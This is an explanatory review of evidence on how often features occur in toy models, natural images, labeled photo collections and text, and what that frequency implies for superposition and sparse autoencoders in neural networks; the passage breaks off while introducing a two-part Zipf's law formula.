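This is some of the better evidence that superposition matters outside toy models. A loss proportional to 1/*m* would not by itself distinguish strong superposition from weak, because weak superposition with α = 2 gives the same slope. The overlaps between directions are more direct evidence of strong superposition. But strong superposition gives nearly the same slope for a wide range of frequency distributions, so we can't infer from the slope how often natural features occur.

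Common and rare features can also be stored differently within one model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared several toy experiments and found that when features fire at equal rates, their directions can be close to an equiangular tight frame, an arrangement in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. When the rates are unequal, only the more frequent features have directions close to this arrangement. The researchers add that the average load must be small enough. They also prove that for random on/off features with well-spread directions, a ReLU can very probably identify all the active features at loads up to the order of *m*/log *n*.

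*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) used real word data, so the experimenters could not set the frequencies. In a model of width 800, the 522 most frequent words were in what the paper calls linear superposition, which exploits correlations between words, while 4,073 others relied on nonlinear filtering of interference. Frequency and correlation are hard to separate in such data.

### Reading rare features when the answer is known

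In all of these experiments, a model learns the directions of its features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead fixes the directions in advance, to test whether sparse autoencoders can find features when the true features are known. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. The directions start random, and a short optimization then pushes them further apart. Each sample is the sum of the directions of its active features, scaled by how strongly each one fires.

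The firing rates follow a Zipf-like curve with an exponent of 0.5, from 40% for the most common feature down to 0.05%. About 34 features are active on an average sample. Under the earlier formula for random directions, √(*k*/*m*), the noise in each reading would be about 0.21 of the signal. But the features are not independent. Two thirds of them belong to trees in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", is active, and features with the same parent never fire together.

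Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first trained linear probes, which learn from correct labels, on the 4,096 most frequent features. The average F1 score was 0.974. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1. The probes were also 99.98% accurate, but accuracy is less informative here because always answering "absent" for a feature that fires on 0.5% of samples is already 99.5% accurate. The F1 score is good evidence that features can share space at this load and remain readable, at least for the most frequent quarter of them.

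Sparse autoencoders, which get no labels, did worse, with the best type reaching an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each autoencoder only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the synthetic features had no latent of their own. They did this because they expect that autoencoders for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

They write that very rare features are difficult to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the error. The main scores are averages, so they don't show how quickly recovery gets worse as features become rarer. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main problem, since even a feature that fires on 0.05% of samples appears about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. But such a feature contributes several hundred times less to the reconstruction error than the most common feature does, so an autoencoder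 with too few latents reduces its error more by using them for common features. The rare feature dropped out of the pentagon for much the same reason.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also lowered every firing rate by a common factor and found broadly the same ranking of autoencoder types. When they instead reduced the number of dimensions, which crowded the features more, every type reconstructed the samples less accurately except the matching pursuit autoencoder. Its reconstructions improved, but it identified the true features less well. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, which matters when using autoencoders to count features in real models.

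The choice of firing rates also greatly affects the average load. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify their curve by pointing to power laws in natural data, and acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features or the strength of their correlations. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) also uses a power law to imitate natural data, but requires the exponent to be above 1. With an exponent of 1.5, even a million features would have an average load of at most 2.6, because the firing rates fall so fast that adding features hardly increases their sum. With an exponent of 0.5 and a top rate of 40%, a million features would have an average load of about 800. Both datasets consist mostly of rare features, but the number active at once depends on the exponent, which the experimenters assumed.

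### Changing the loss

All the toy models above also use a loss that covers every feature on every input, including the many that are absent, so a false reading of an absent feature adds as much to the loss as an equally large error on a present one. Two researchers tried a different loss in an informal experiment that took about 30 hours, and they were not confident in the results.

One experiment used 100 features in two dimensions and no ReLU. Every training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 was present with a fixed probability, at a value of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone. When that probability was 95%, the trained model still represented 31 of the 100 features accurately, meaning that a feature's own output was the highest when that feature was presented alone. When the other features were always absent,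 the number was well over 50.

This doesn't contradict the result that a linear model gains nothing from superposition, because that result assumes a loss on all the features. The new loss doesn't penalize a false reading of a feature that isn't the target. If the target is the only feature present, any set of directions of length 1 gives a perfect score, even if all 100 features have the same direction, because the model doesn't have to tell them apart. Researchers who responded to the experiment objected on similar grounds that the task was unrealistically easy. A real network has to read its features with little interference as well as store them.

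The data also remained sparse in the sense that only the target feature could be strong. Almost every feature was active, but the weak contributions of the others largely cancel when their directions are spread around a circle.

The experiment shows that no single firing rate marks the point where superposition becomes worthwhile. Low firing rates help by making collisions less frequent, but how much a collision or false reading raises the loss depends on the task. The usual loss for language models falls between the two used here. It depends only on the probability given to the correct next token, but a false reading that favors another token lowers that probability. A language model might therefore tolerate interference that never changes its predictions, and so store more common features in superposition than a model trained on squared error could.

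## Image statistics: how often edges and curves occur

In the toy models, the experimenters chose how often each feature fired, but in natural images this has to be measured. Vision scientists were the first to try, because they wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at one orientation. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) proposed that these cells form a sparse code, in which each cell responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. He applied filters to 55 photographs of natural scenes and measured the kurtosis of the outputs (the weight of occasional large values). It was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of the cells.

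Two years later, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field conjectured that images, too, can each be described with a small number of descriptors from a large set. The 1997 paper that interpretability researchers cite is a longer account of the same work. The descriptors are small patterns of light and dark, so the work, like the JPEG evidence, doesn't extend to features such as dog heads.

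### Why pairs of pixels miss edges

The simplest statistic of an image is how closely two pixels a given distance apart match in brightness. These pairwise correlations contain the same information as the power spectrum, which records how much contrast an image has in waves of each width and direction. An edge also depends on where those waves fall. At a sharp edge, waves of every width pass from dark to light at the same place. Shifting each wave by a random amount turns the edge into cloudy noise but leaves the power spectrum and every pairwise correlation unchanged.

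Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, used a drawing of squiggly lines to show that the statistics of pixel pairs do not capture lines. They recorded the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart and generated a new image with similar pair statistics, but it contained no lines. When they repeated this with blocks of nine neighboring pixels, short line segments appeared. Any two dark pixels lie on a straight line, so it takes at least a third to distinguish a real line from a coincidence.

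Principal components analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns in data, uses only pairwise correlations. When Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of natural scenes, it produced waves that filled the whole patch. It produces the same kind of waves from noise that has a photograph's power spectrum but no edges.

### Learning edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field's alternative describes a patch of image, *I*, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ. They looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimize

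Σₓ,ᵧ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σᵢ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second penalizes activity, where σᵢ is the typical size of a coefficient, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *S* is a function such as |*x*| or log(1 + *x*²). Both functions give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, if two coefficients have a total squared activity of 1, the penalty with |*x*| is 1 when only one is active and about 1.41 when they share the activity equally. With log(1 + *x*²), the penalties are 0.69 and 0.81.

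For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for the current patterns, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Sparse autoencoders minimize a loss of the same form, but an encoder computes the coefficients in one step.

Olshausen and Field trained 144 patterns on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. Nearly all became small edge-like filters, each confined to one part of the patch, with one orientation and a limited range of widths. Only the coarsest spread further. In a second run, with 192 patterns and 16-by-16-pixel patches, the distribution of the coefficients had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Its kurtosis was 20, compared with 7.0 for the random patterns that training began with. Patches rebuilt from these coefficients had an error of about 10% of the image variance.

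Part of this result comes from the cost function, which rewards sparse coefficients, rather than from the images. Even the random patterns had heavy-tailed coefficients, which Olshausen and Field attributed to the sparseness penalty. But they also ran the algorithm on artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, a few full-width gratings, or a few overlapping edge-like patches, and each time it recovered the components they had used. Since the components it finds depend on the images, the edges it finds in photographs are evidence about the structure of photographs.

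It is weaker evidence about firing rates, because the coefficients have no clear off state. If a coefficient were exactly zero except on a fraction *p* of patches, where it followed a bell curve, its kurtosis would be 3/*p*. A kurtosis of 20 would then mean a firing rate of 15%, or 13% if the figure is an excess over the bell curve's own kurtosis of 3. But a smooth distribution that is almost never exactly zero can have the same kurtosis. These experiments also used no more patterns than there were pixels in a patch. Olshausen and Field examined larger sets in 1997. In a larger set, overlapping patterns can describe the same image in many ways, and the penalty selects only those needed for that image.

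### Opaque objects

Photographs have edges because objects are opaque. Each point in an image shows the nearest object, and brightness tends to change abruptly where one object ends and another begins. The dead-leaves model simulates only this effect. Flat shapes of random size, position and brightness fall on top of one another, like leaves on the ground, until they cover the picture. Georges Matheron introduced the model in 1968 to study materials.

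Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, compared the model with two large collections of photographs. In the model, two points have the same brightness if they lie on the same object and independent brightnesses if they don't. The distribution of brightness differences therefore has a spike at zero, from pairs on the same object, and broad tails, from pairs on different objects. After Lee and colleagues averaged the simulated images over each pixel, as a camera does, the distribution closely resembled the one in photographs.

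If a boundary between two nearby points counts as an edge, the model gives edges an exact firing rate. Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, worked out the probability of every possible arrangement of objects across a set of points. When the points are much closer together than the size of the smallest object, the probability that they fall on *N* different objects is proportional to

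(*u*/*r*)^(*N*−1)

where *u* is the greatest distance between the points and *r* is the smallest object size. An edge needs two objects, a T-junction (where one boundary disappears behind another object) needs three, and more complicated features need more. If *u* is a tenth of *r*, edges have a probability of the order of 10%, T-junctions 1%, and features with four objects 0.1%. This is the clearest physical reason for expecting complex local features to be rarer than simple ones.

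The result depends heavily on having no small objects. To imitate photographs, Lee and colleagues used disks with radii from an eighth of a pixel to 2,048 pixels, with small disks far more common than large ones. Their formula implies that two points one pixel apart lie on different objects about 42% of the time. This falls to about 3% if the smallest disk has a radius of 8 pixels. Lee and colleagues also prove that as the minimum size shrinks to zero, microscopic objects come to cover the whole image. So opacity alone doesn't make boundaries rare, and they are common in cluttered scenes, though camera pixels blur the smallest ones into texture.

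Lee and colleagues took the logarithm of brightness in photographs, subtracted neighboring pixels, and found that the distribution of the differences closely followed a curve proportional to exp(−|*x*/*s*|^0.68), where *s* sets the scale. If an edge is any difference above a chosen threshold, the curve can be used to calculate how often edges occur. About 20% of differences are larger than one standard deviation, 6% are larger than two, 2% are larger than three and 0.3% are larger than five. For a bell curve, 32% would be larger than one standard deviation and less than one in a million would be larger than five. Photographs therefore have more places where brightness barely changes than a bell curve would predict, and also far more extreme jumps. There is no gap between small and large differences that would provide a natural threshold for an edge.

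The shape of this distribution barely changed when Lee and colleagues shrank the photographs by averaging blocks of two, four or eight pixels on a side. A coarse-scale edge detector should therefore fire at about the same share of positions as a fine-scale one. Covering a larger area would not by itself make a feature rarer, so if features deeper in an image network are rarer, as Elhage and colleagues assumed for floppy ears, it must be because they are more specific.

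How often edges occur also depends on the type of scene. In one of the collections, with hand-labeled pixels, sky made up about 11% of the pixels, and its brightness differences were concentrated near zero. Buildings, cars and other man-made things had a larger share of moderately large differences than vegetation did. A single firing rate for edges averages over these cases.

### More horizontal and vertical edges

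In photographs of natural scenes, horizontal and vertical edges are the most common and diagonal edges the least. Vision researchers measured this in 653 photographs by calculating, around each pixel, how strongly brightness changed and whether it changed mainly in one direction. They kept only the places with both a strong change and a clear direction. The pattern was similar at every scale they examined. It also appeared in photographs of mostly man-made scenes, though the peaks at horizontal and vertical had different heights.

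Lee and colleagues attribute the same bias in their photographs to tree trunks, the horizon and buildings. A dead-leaves model made of disks has no preferred direction, so it lacks the bias.

These measurements give the relative frequency of each orientation among strong edges, not how common strong edges are. The researchers discarded every place below the 68th percentile for strength of change, so at most 32% of places could pass, regardless of what the photographs contained. The relative frequencies still matter for superposition, because edge detectors with evenly spaced orientations would fire at unequal rates even if they were otherwise identical. In the pentagon experiment, a feature that was sufficiently rarer than its neighbors was no longer represented.

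### Heavy tails without edges

Critics of the sparse coding argument pointed out in the 1990s that heavy tails don't require edges. Some parts of a photograph, such as sunlit gravel, have high contrast, and others, such as fog, have low contrast. Suppose every filter's output follows a bell curve on every patch, but the curve is five times wider on the 10% of patches with high contrast. The pooled outputs then have a kurtosis of about 16, even though the images contain no edges.

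The critics found that varying contrast predicted the kurtosis of filter outputs well for any filter that ignores overall brightness. Of the filters they tested, the one with the highest kurtosis was the difference between two neighboring pixels, which looks nothing like the receptive field of a cell in the visual cortex. This is hard to reconcile with Field's result that kurtosis peaks at the bandwidth of those cells. Lee and colleagues likewise note that almost any filter gives a kurtosis above 3 on almost any collection of images.

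Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, model each filter output as a Gaussian variable multiplied by a hidden scale that reflects the local structure of the image. The model fits both the heavy tails of the outputs and the tendency of nearby filters to have large outputs in the same places. Dividing the outputs by an estimate of the hidden scale makes their distribution roughly Gaussian.

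The objection weakens the claim about load more than the claim that each feature is rare. In the invented patches above, if a filter fires when its output is more than five times its typical size on a low-contrast patch, each filter fires on about 3% of patches. But practically all of that firing happens on the high-contrast patches, where about a third of the filters fire at once. With 100 filters, the average load is about 3 across all patches, but about 32 on patches where any filter fires. Estimating collisions by multiplying firing rates would therefore give a badly wrong answer here.

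Edges cause some of this clustering. Pitkow explains that a boundary usually extends for some distance, so when one filter responds strongly to it, a nearby filter has a good chance of overlapping the same boundary. The nearby filter's output may be positive or negative, depending on how the boundary crosses it. The two outputs can therefore be uncorrelated and still tend to be large in magnitude at the same time.

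Varying contrast doesn't explain everything. Lee and colleagues plotted one filter's output against another's and found that the lines of equal probability have corners and cusps where an extended edge or a T-junction would put them. If all the heavy tails came from a shared scale, these lines would be ellipses. Their filters were very simple ones that compare neighboring pixels, which show these shapes more clearly than smooth filters do. Their dead-leaves images, built only from disks, have nearly the same corners and cusps, so the shapes are not just a side effect of the many horizontal and vertical edges in photographs. A contrast factor that multiplies every filter's output on a patch by the same amount also can't explain why Olshausen and Field's algorithm settled on localized, oriented patterns.

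Pitkow notes that photographs have a roughly bell-shaped distribution after one divides by the local contrast, but dead-leaves images don't, so object boundaries can't be the cause of this property. Photographs apparently contain both sharp boundaries between objects and large regional differences in contrast. Researchers still use dead-leaves models to separate these causes, and *deadleaves* (Mahncke et al., 2026) provides software for generating the images.

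An edge-based code may also save few bits. Training reduced the entropy of Olshausen and Field's coefficients, the average information needed to record each one, from 4.6 bits to 4.0, or by about 13%. The 4.6-bit figure is for random patterns, and a well-designed code without oriented patterns might come closer to 4.0. Olshausen and Field had followed Barlow's idea of a minimum-entropy code, but in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) Barlow concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. This weakens compression as an explanation of why the visual cortex has edge-detecting cells, but it has little bearing on how often edges occur, since a feature can be rare and still save few bits on an average patch.

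### How often a curve detector fires

Curves are harder to count than edges because no simple formula detects them. Researchers have instead measured how often a trained network's curve detectors fire. The best-studied curve detectors are a family of ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1.

One curve detector, neuron 3b:379, has an average input of about −200 before its ReLU. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, and the researchers say the curve detector family fires on about 10% of positions. By the 10% convention for dense latents, this neuron would be dense, or nearly so.

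Most of this firing is very weak. Above zero, the neuron's activations follow an exponential distribution, so each further step in strength reduces the frequency by the same factor. If the whole tail is exponential, the frequency of "a curve" at any threshold follows from the 11%:

| Activation must exceed | Share of cases | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 100% |
| The average activation when firing | 4% | 74% |
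| 3 times that average | 0.5% | 20% |
| 5 times that average | 0.07% | 4% |
| 10 times that average | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

The curve is therefore present in one case in nine or one in 200,000, depending on the cutoff. To find out where the cutoff should be, one of the researchers labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sampled a fixed number of images from each activation range and sorted them into four groups: curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves (for example, too flat or interrupted by an angle), images with no curve, and curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

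The strongest activations came from clear curves, and weak ones often came from imperfect curves. Inputs close to the firing threshold tended to be straight lines. The labeler had noticed no curve in many of the images that made the neuron fire weakly, but the researchers found subtle curves in many of them when they traced which parts of the image had excited the neuron. After looking at so many curves, the labeler had also begun to see afterimages of them and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion.

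Strong activations are so rare that most images labeled as curves appear to be ones where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labeling errors, since even a small error rate among the huge number of weak cases would produce more false curve labels than there are strong cases. For the same reason, they didn't report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

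They proposed weighting each activation by its size because a strong activation affects the rest of the network more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The same weighting makes sense for interference. A feature that fires at a tenth of its usual strength causes a tenth of the usual error in the features that overlap with it, and a hundredth of the squared error. In the exponential case, the 0.5% of cases above three times the average account for about 42% of the total squared activation. Counting every activation above zero as full strength therefore overstates how much the curve detector interferes with overlapping features.

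If ten curve detectors each fire at 10% of positions, an average of one is active per position, but they don't fire independently. Each responds most to its preferred orientation and gradually less to others, so a curve between two preferred orientations can activate both detectors. A small circle contains every orientation. A position on a blank wall may activate none of the detectors.

The ten neurons also don't account for all of the network's curve features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network and found further curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covered. She examined 3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two latents that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. When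 she raised the penalty on activity, the third latent weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests the third was a flaw in the autoencoder. If so, the neuron's firing rate combines those of two rarer features, and counting by neuron overstates how common each one is.

Gorton gives no firing rates for these latents, though other researchers have measured them in later vision models. Her training sample would not provide them either, because she chose positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This saved computation, since most positions in an image, such as those on backgrounds, produce only small activations. That fits the picture of quiet and busy regions, in which many features are absent or present together.

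## Object counts: how often dogs and pizza appear in image collections

Objects are easier to count than edges and curves, because people have labeled them by hand in hundreds of thousands of photographs used to train and test image models. Vision researchers had to count edges and curves indirectly, through filters and neurons. Dogs and pizza are useful test cases because both appear in ImageNet and COCO, two of the most widely used collections, which researchers gathered in very different ways.

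### Dogs in ImageNet, pizza in COCO

ImageNet contains more than 14 million images sorted by subject, but most work on image networks uses a smaller set with 1,000 classes, made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers built the smaller set, which has 120 classes for dog breeds and one for pizza. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so 12% of those images are labeled as dogs and 0.1% as pizza.

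These percentages reflect the organizers' choices. They found images by typing each class name into search engines, so the frequency of a class depends on how many images they kept. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could distinguish very similar categories. This implies that only about 30 of the earlier classes were breeds and that the change roughly quadrupled the share of dog images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the 1,000 classes "a rather skewed subset" of ImageNet.

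Google researchers trained InceptionV1 on these competition images. Counted by image, "dog" was not a rare feature in its training data, although any single breed was. This matters for the evidence on superposition because the model's dog neurons also carry its car feature.

*Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a collection of photographs chosen to show everyday scenes instead of one clear subject. COCO's 2017 training annotations mark a dog in 4,385 of 118,287 images (3.7%) and a pizza in 3,166 (2.7%). Dogs are less than a third as common in COCO as in ImageNet, while pizza is 27 times as common. Some of the difference for pizza arises because ImageNet gives each image only one label, so a pizza in a photograph labeled "restaurant" isn't counted.

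COCO is not a random sample of photographs either. According to Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogs datasets, COCO's creators wanted categories common enough to provide many examples, so the category list can't show that most objects are rare. Dogs rank 19th of the 80 categories in the 2017 release, and people appear in about 54% of the labeled images.

COCO images contain 3.5 categories on average, and only 10% contain just one, compared with over 60% of images in ImageNet. COCO originally had 91 categories, so the average category appears in 3.8% of images, and dogs are about that common.

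### From images to positions

The rate per position also depends on how much of the image an object covers. In ImageNet's competition images, the smallest rectangle containing an object covers 35.8% of the image on average. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) reports a median object scale, relative to the image, of 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO. Squaring these scales gives about 31% and 1% of the image area, respectively.

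Dogs tend to be larger than the typical COCO object. In a second set of ImageNet images, made for detecting several objects at once, Russakovsky and colleagues found that the average dog fills 28.9% of the image. These figures allow a rough estimate, if we assume that a dog's head takes up a fifth of the rectangle around the dog:

- In ImageNet, dogs cover about 12% × 36%, or 4.3%, of positions, and dog heads about 0.9%.
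- In COCO, dogs cover about 3.7% × 29%, or 1.1%, of positions, and dog heads about 0.2%. The true figures are probably lower, since COCO's objects are usually smaller.

Dog heads appear in a fairly large share of ImageNet images and a smaller share of COCO images, but they cover a small share of positions in both. Pizzas also cover a small share of positions. Even if they filled as much of their images as COCO's dining tables do, they would cover about 1.2% of positions in COCO. In ImageNet, they can't cover much more than 0.1%.

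For COCO's most common categories, Dataset Ninja lists the average area they cover in the images that contain them. Multiplying this by the share of images gives the share of all positions:

| Category | Share of images | Area where present | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| Dining table | 10% | 44% | 4.4% |
| Car | 10% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Bottle | 7.2% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
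| Handbag | 5.8% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The areas are somewhat too large because they include rectangles around objects as well as exact outlines. Even so, a feature for "person" would be dense in COCO whether we count images or positions. For small objects such as bottles, counting positions instead of images makes the feature more than twenty times rarer.

### A long tail of categories

COCO labels only eighty common categories, but photographs show thousands of other things. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) relabeled COCO's images with a much longer list. Annotators returned to each image repeatedly, each time marking an object of a kind not yet marked, until three of them had found nothing to add. Two people had to agree on a name before it entered the dataset.

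Gupta and colleagues call a category rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if in 11 to 100, and frequent if in more than 100. *MosaicFusion* (2023), which uses the first full version of the dataset, counts 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent categories in about 100,000 training images. The rare and common categories, two thirds of the total, therefore each appear in at most 0.1% of the images, which is rare by the standards of superposition.

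These rates differ from natural ones. To save work, Gupta and colleagues limited each category to about 1% of the images, so the dataset understates how common dogs are. It also makes rare categories look even rarer than they are, because annotators overlooked some objects and labeled each category exhaustively on only some of the images.

They probably don't explain the whole tail, because new categories kept appearing as the dataset grew. After quality checks, the first 5,000 images contained 830 categories, and a release with 82,000 images contained 1,230. Annotators had to choose from a list of 1,723 names, so the count could not have grown indefinitely.

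Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, made a smaller but more complete count. She and three other people tried to label everything in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from kitchens to mountains. They marked 48,167 objects, which covered 85% of the average image. After Greene corrected spelling and merged synonyms, 617 labels remained. Of these, 22.7% appeared only once. An object's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as in Zipf's law for words.

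The most common label was "sky", in 66% of the photographs, followed by "tree" in 39% and "building" in 33%. Cars appeared in 18% of all photographs but in 89% of street scenes. An object's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of scenes, and half of Greene's 16 scene types were outdoors.

The median photograph had 6 different labels, or about 1% of the list. This supports the claim that few object categories are present at once, even when people label almost everything they can name. The number of different labels also varied with the scene. Kitchens averaged 19.5, about six times the average of 3.2 for mountain scenes.

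Merging labels affects how many rare categories there are. Greene started with 1,767 different labels, and 40% of her corrections replaced a specific description, such as "side view of car", with a general name. She found that the relationship between frequency and rank didn't depend strongly on this cleaning, so misspellings and overly specific names don't fully explain the long tail.

### Counting 4,029 concepts in web data

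Many recent image models learn from web images and captions, which are far too numerous for people to label. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five such datasets, each with between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. The concepts came from 27 datasets used to test models. Most were objects, but some were activities, such as brushing teeth, or places, such as abbeys.

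To search the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an index of which captions contained each one. A concept of several words matched any caption that contained all of them, in any position, so a caption about a jacket covered in dust would count as a match for "dust jacket". To search the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures, and gave it a short description of each concept written by GPT-4. They set a strict threshold for the tags because they preferred missing some real examples to counting false ones. Their main counts include only pairs in which both the caption and the image matched, which would usually exclude the dusty jacket.

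In every dataset, more than two thirds of the concepts had frequencies that Udandarao and colleagues call almost negligible. They don't give a cutoff, but a list of 290 especially rare concepts, including eggnog, the letter opener and the Tibetan mastiff, gives an idea of the scale. The median concept on that list had 97.5 matches in LAION-400M, the largest dataset, or about one in every four million pairs.

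The share of nearly absent concepts depends on which concepts the researchers searched for. They took some of their concepts from tests on bird species, flowers and models of aircraft, which include many obscure items. An open-ended count depends less on such choices. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022) reports more than 584,000 concepts in the captions of about 12 million image-text pairs. The most common, "view", appeared 185,363 times, or in roughly 1.5% of captions. The 10,000th, "candle holder", appeared 501 times, or about once in 24,000 captions, and more than 570,000 concepts ranked below it.

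The two papers differ on how similar the datasets are. Udandarao and colleagues found strong correlations between concept frequencies in different datasets, from 0.63 to 0.97, and suggest that web data have much the same long tail however people filter them. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* found less overlap than expected between the 10,000 most common concepts in three datasets, although the datasets came from similar sources. These findings can both be true, because Udandarao and colleagues compare a fixed list of concepts, while the other paper also counts whatever else the captions mention.

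Captions are also an unreliable record of what an image shows, so counting how often they mention an object doesn't reliably measure how often it appears. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if its caption and image had no concept in common. They found that 5% of pairs were misaligned in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, whose captions come directly from users of the photo site Flickr. When they checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand, they got similar figures of 7% and 40.5%. Even an aligned caption can leave out most of the objects in a picture, since it only has to share one concept with the image.

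### Rare concepts and model performance

Udandarao and colleagues then compared these counts with the performance of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A CLIP model can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, without any training on labeled examples of the classes. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency added a similar number of percentage points. Here are the results for a small model trained on CC-3M, a dataset of about 3 million pairs, and a larger one trained on LAION-400M:

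| Matching pairs found | Accuracy, CC-3M model | Accuracy, LAION-400M model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 1–10 | 14% | 59% |
| 10–100 | 20% | 62% |
| 100–1,000 | 33% | 68% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44% | 77% |

The trend is clear for the smaller model, but the larger one recognized concepts with no matches about as well as those with a few. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses many real examples, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a concept was absent. The larger model may also have identified some absent concepts from their names or from similar concepts in its training data.

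The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they examined models trained only on synthetic images and captions. The main exceptions were some very frequent concepts, on which the models were less accurate than expected. Many of these had ambiguous names, such as "watch" and "bear", or covered a wide range of things.

The low accuracy on rare concepts may not be due to superposition, because a real model may have seen too few examples to learn them well. The toy models had unlimited training data, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why they stopped representing features that were much rarer than their neighbors. The table above suggests that the number of examples matters in real models. A concept with 500 matches is more than a hundred times rarer, as a share of the data, in LAION-400M than in CC-3M, yet the LAION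 model is about twice as accurate on such concepts. That model is also larger and saw more data of every kind, which may account for some of the difference.

Model size also seems to matter. Udandarao and colleagues collected new test pictures of the 290 rare concepts from LAION-400M and tested 40 models on them. Among the models trained on one dataset of about two billion pairs, the smallest scored 70% on ImageNet and 44% on the rare concepts. The largest, with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 80% and 64%. The gap narrowed although the dataset was the same, as one would expect if small models lacked room for rare concepts. But there was also less room to improve on ImageNet than on the rare concepts, and the remaining gap need not come from rarity, since similar finches or airliners would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

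*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a model trained with a method that shows rare concepts more often. The model did better on rare ImageNet classes than a comparison model that had seen twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common classes. This is stronger evidence that frequency affects performance, because the experimenters changed the frequencies themselves. The relationship between frequency and performance was again roughly log-linear, although some frequent classes still did poorly. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the link to combinations of concepts.

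### Features without labels

Object counts leave out much of what a network could detect. COCO excludes what vision researchers call "stuff", such as sky, grass and streets, because it has no clear boundaries. *COCO-Stuff* (2016) added labels for it and found that stuff covers most of the image surface and makes up 69.4% of the labeled regions. Sky was also the most common label in Greene's photographs, so counting only separate objects makes visual features look rarer than they are.

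The counts also leave out parts of objects. Greene deleted labels for parts such as chair legs, and COCO outlines whole dogs, not dog heads, so the estimate above relies on an assumed head size. No category covers floppy ears, fur texture or a curve at one orientation, though InceptionV1 has neurons for features like these. Some of these features must be far more common than any one object, since fur appears on cats, bears and coats as well as dogs, and curves appear on almost everything.

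An object can also be missing from a collection's list of categories. The 20 categories in PASCAL VOC, an earlier collection, include dogs but not pizza, so its labels don't show how often pizza appears in its photographs.

The features that object labels omit affect the load more than the rarity of individual categories does. Labels usually give a position only one or two names, such as "pillow" and "bed" where a pillow lies on a bed. At the same position, a network might detect the pillow's color, its fabric, a fold, the edge of a shadow and the fact that the scene is a bedroom. The labels show that most nameable objects are rare, but they give only a lower limit on how many features are active together.

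## Text counts: how often words, names and topics occur

Words in text are easier to count than objects in photographs because they are already separated, so nobody has to label them first. But Elhage and colleagues' examples for text were a reference to Martin Luther King and a clause describing music. Neither is a single word, so word counts are only a starting point.

### Zipf's law

Under Zipf's law in its original form, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. A slightly more general form has an adjustable exponent:

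*F*(*r*) = *C*/*r*^α

Here *F*(*r*) is the share of all running words taken up by the word of rank *r*, and α is 1 in the original law. The most common English word, "the", makes up about 7% of text, so *C* is about 0.07.

The original law can't hold for every rank. Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, point out that with "the" at 7%, the frequencies of the first million or so words would add up to more than 100%. They compared seven possible formulas using word counts from millions of scanned books. For English, the best was a law in two parts:

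*F*(*r*) = 0.0922/*r* up to rank 7,873

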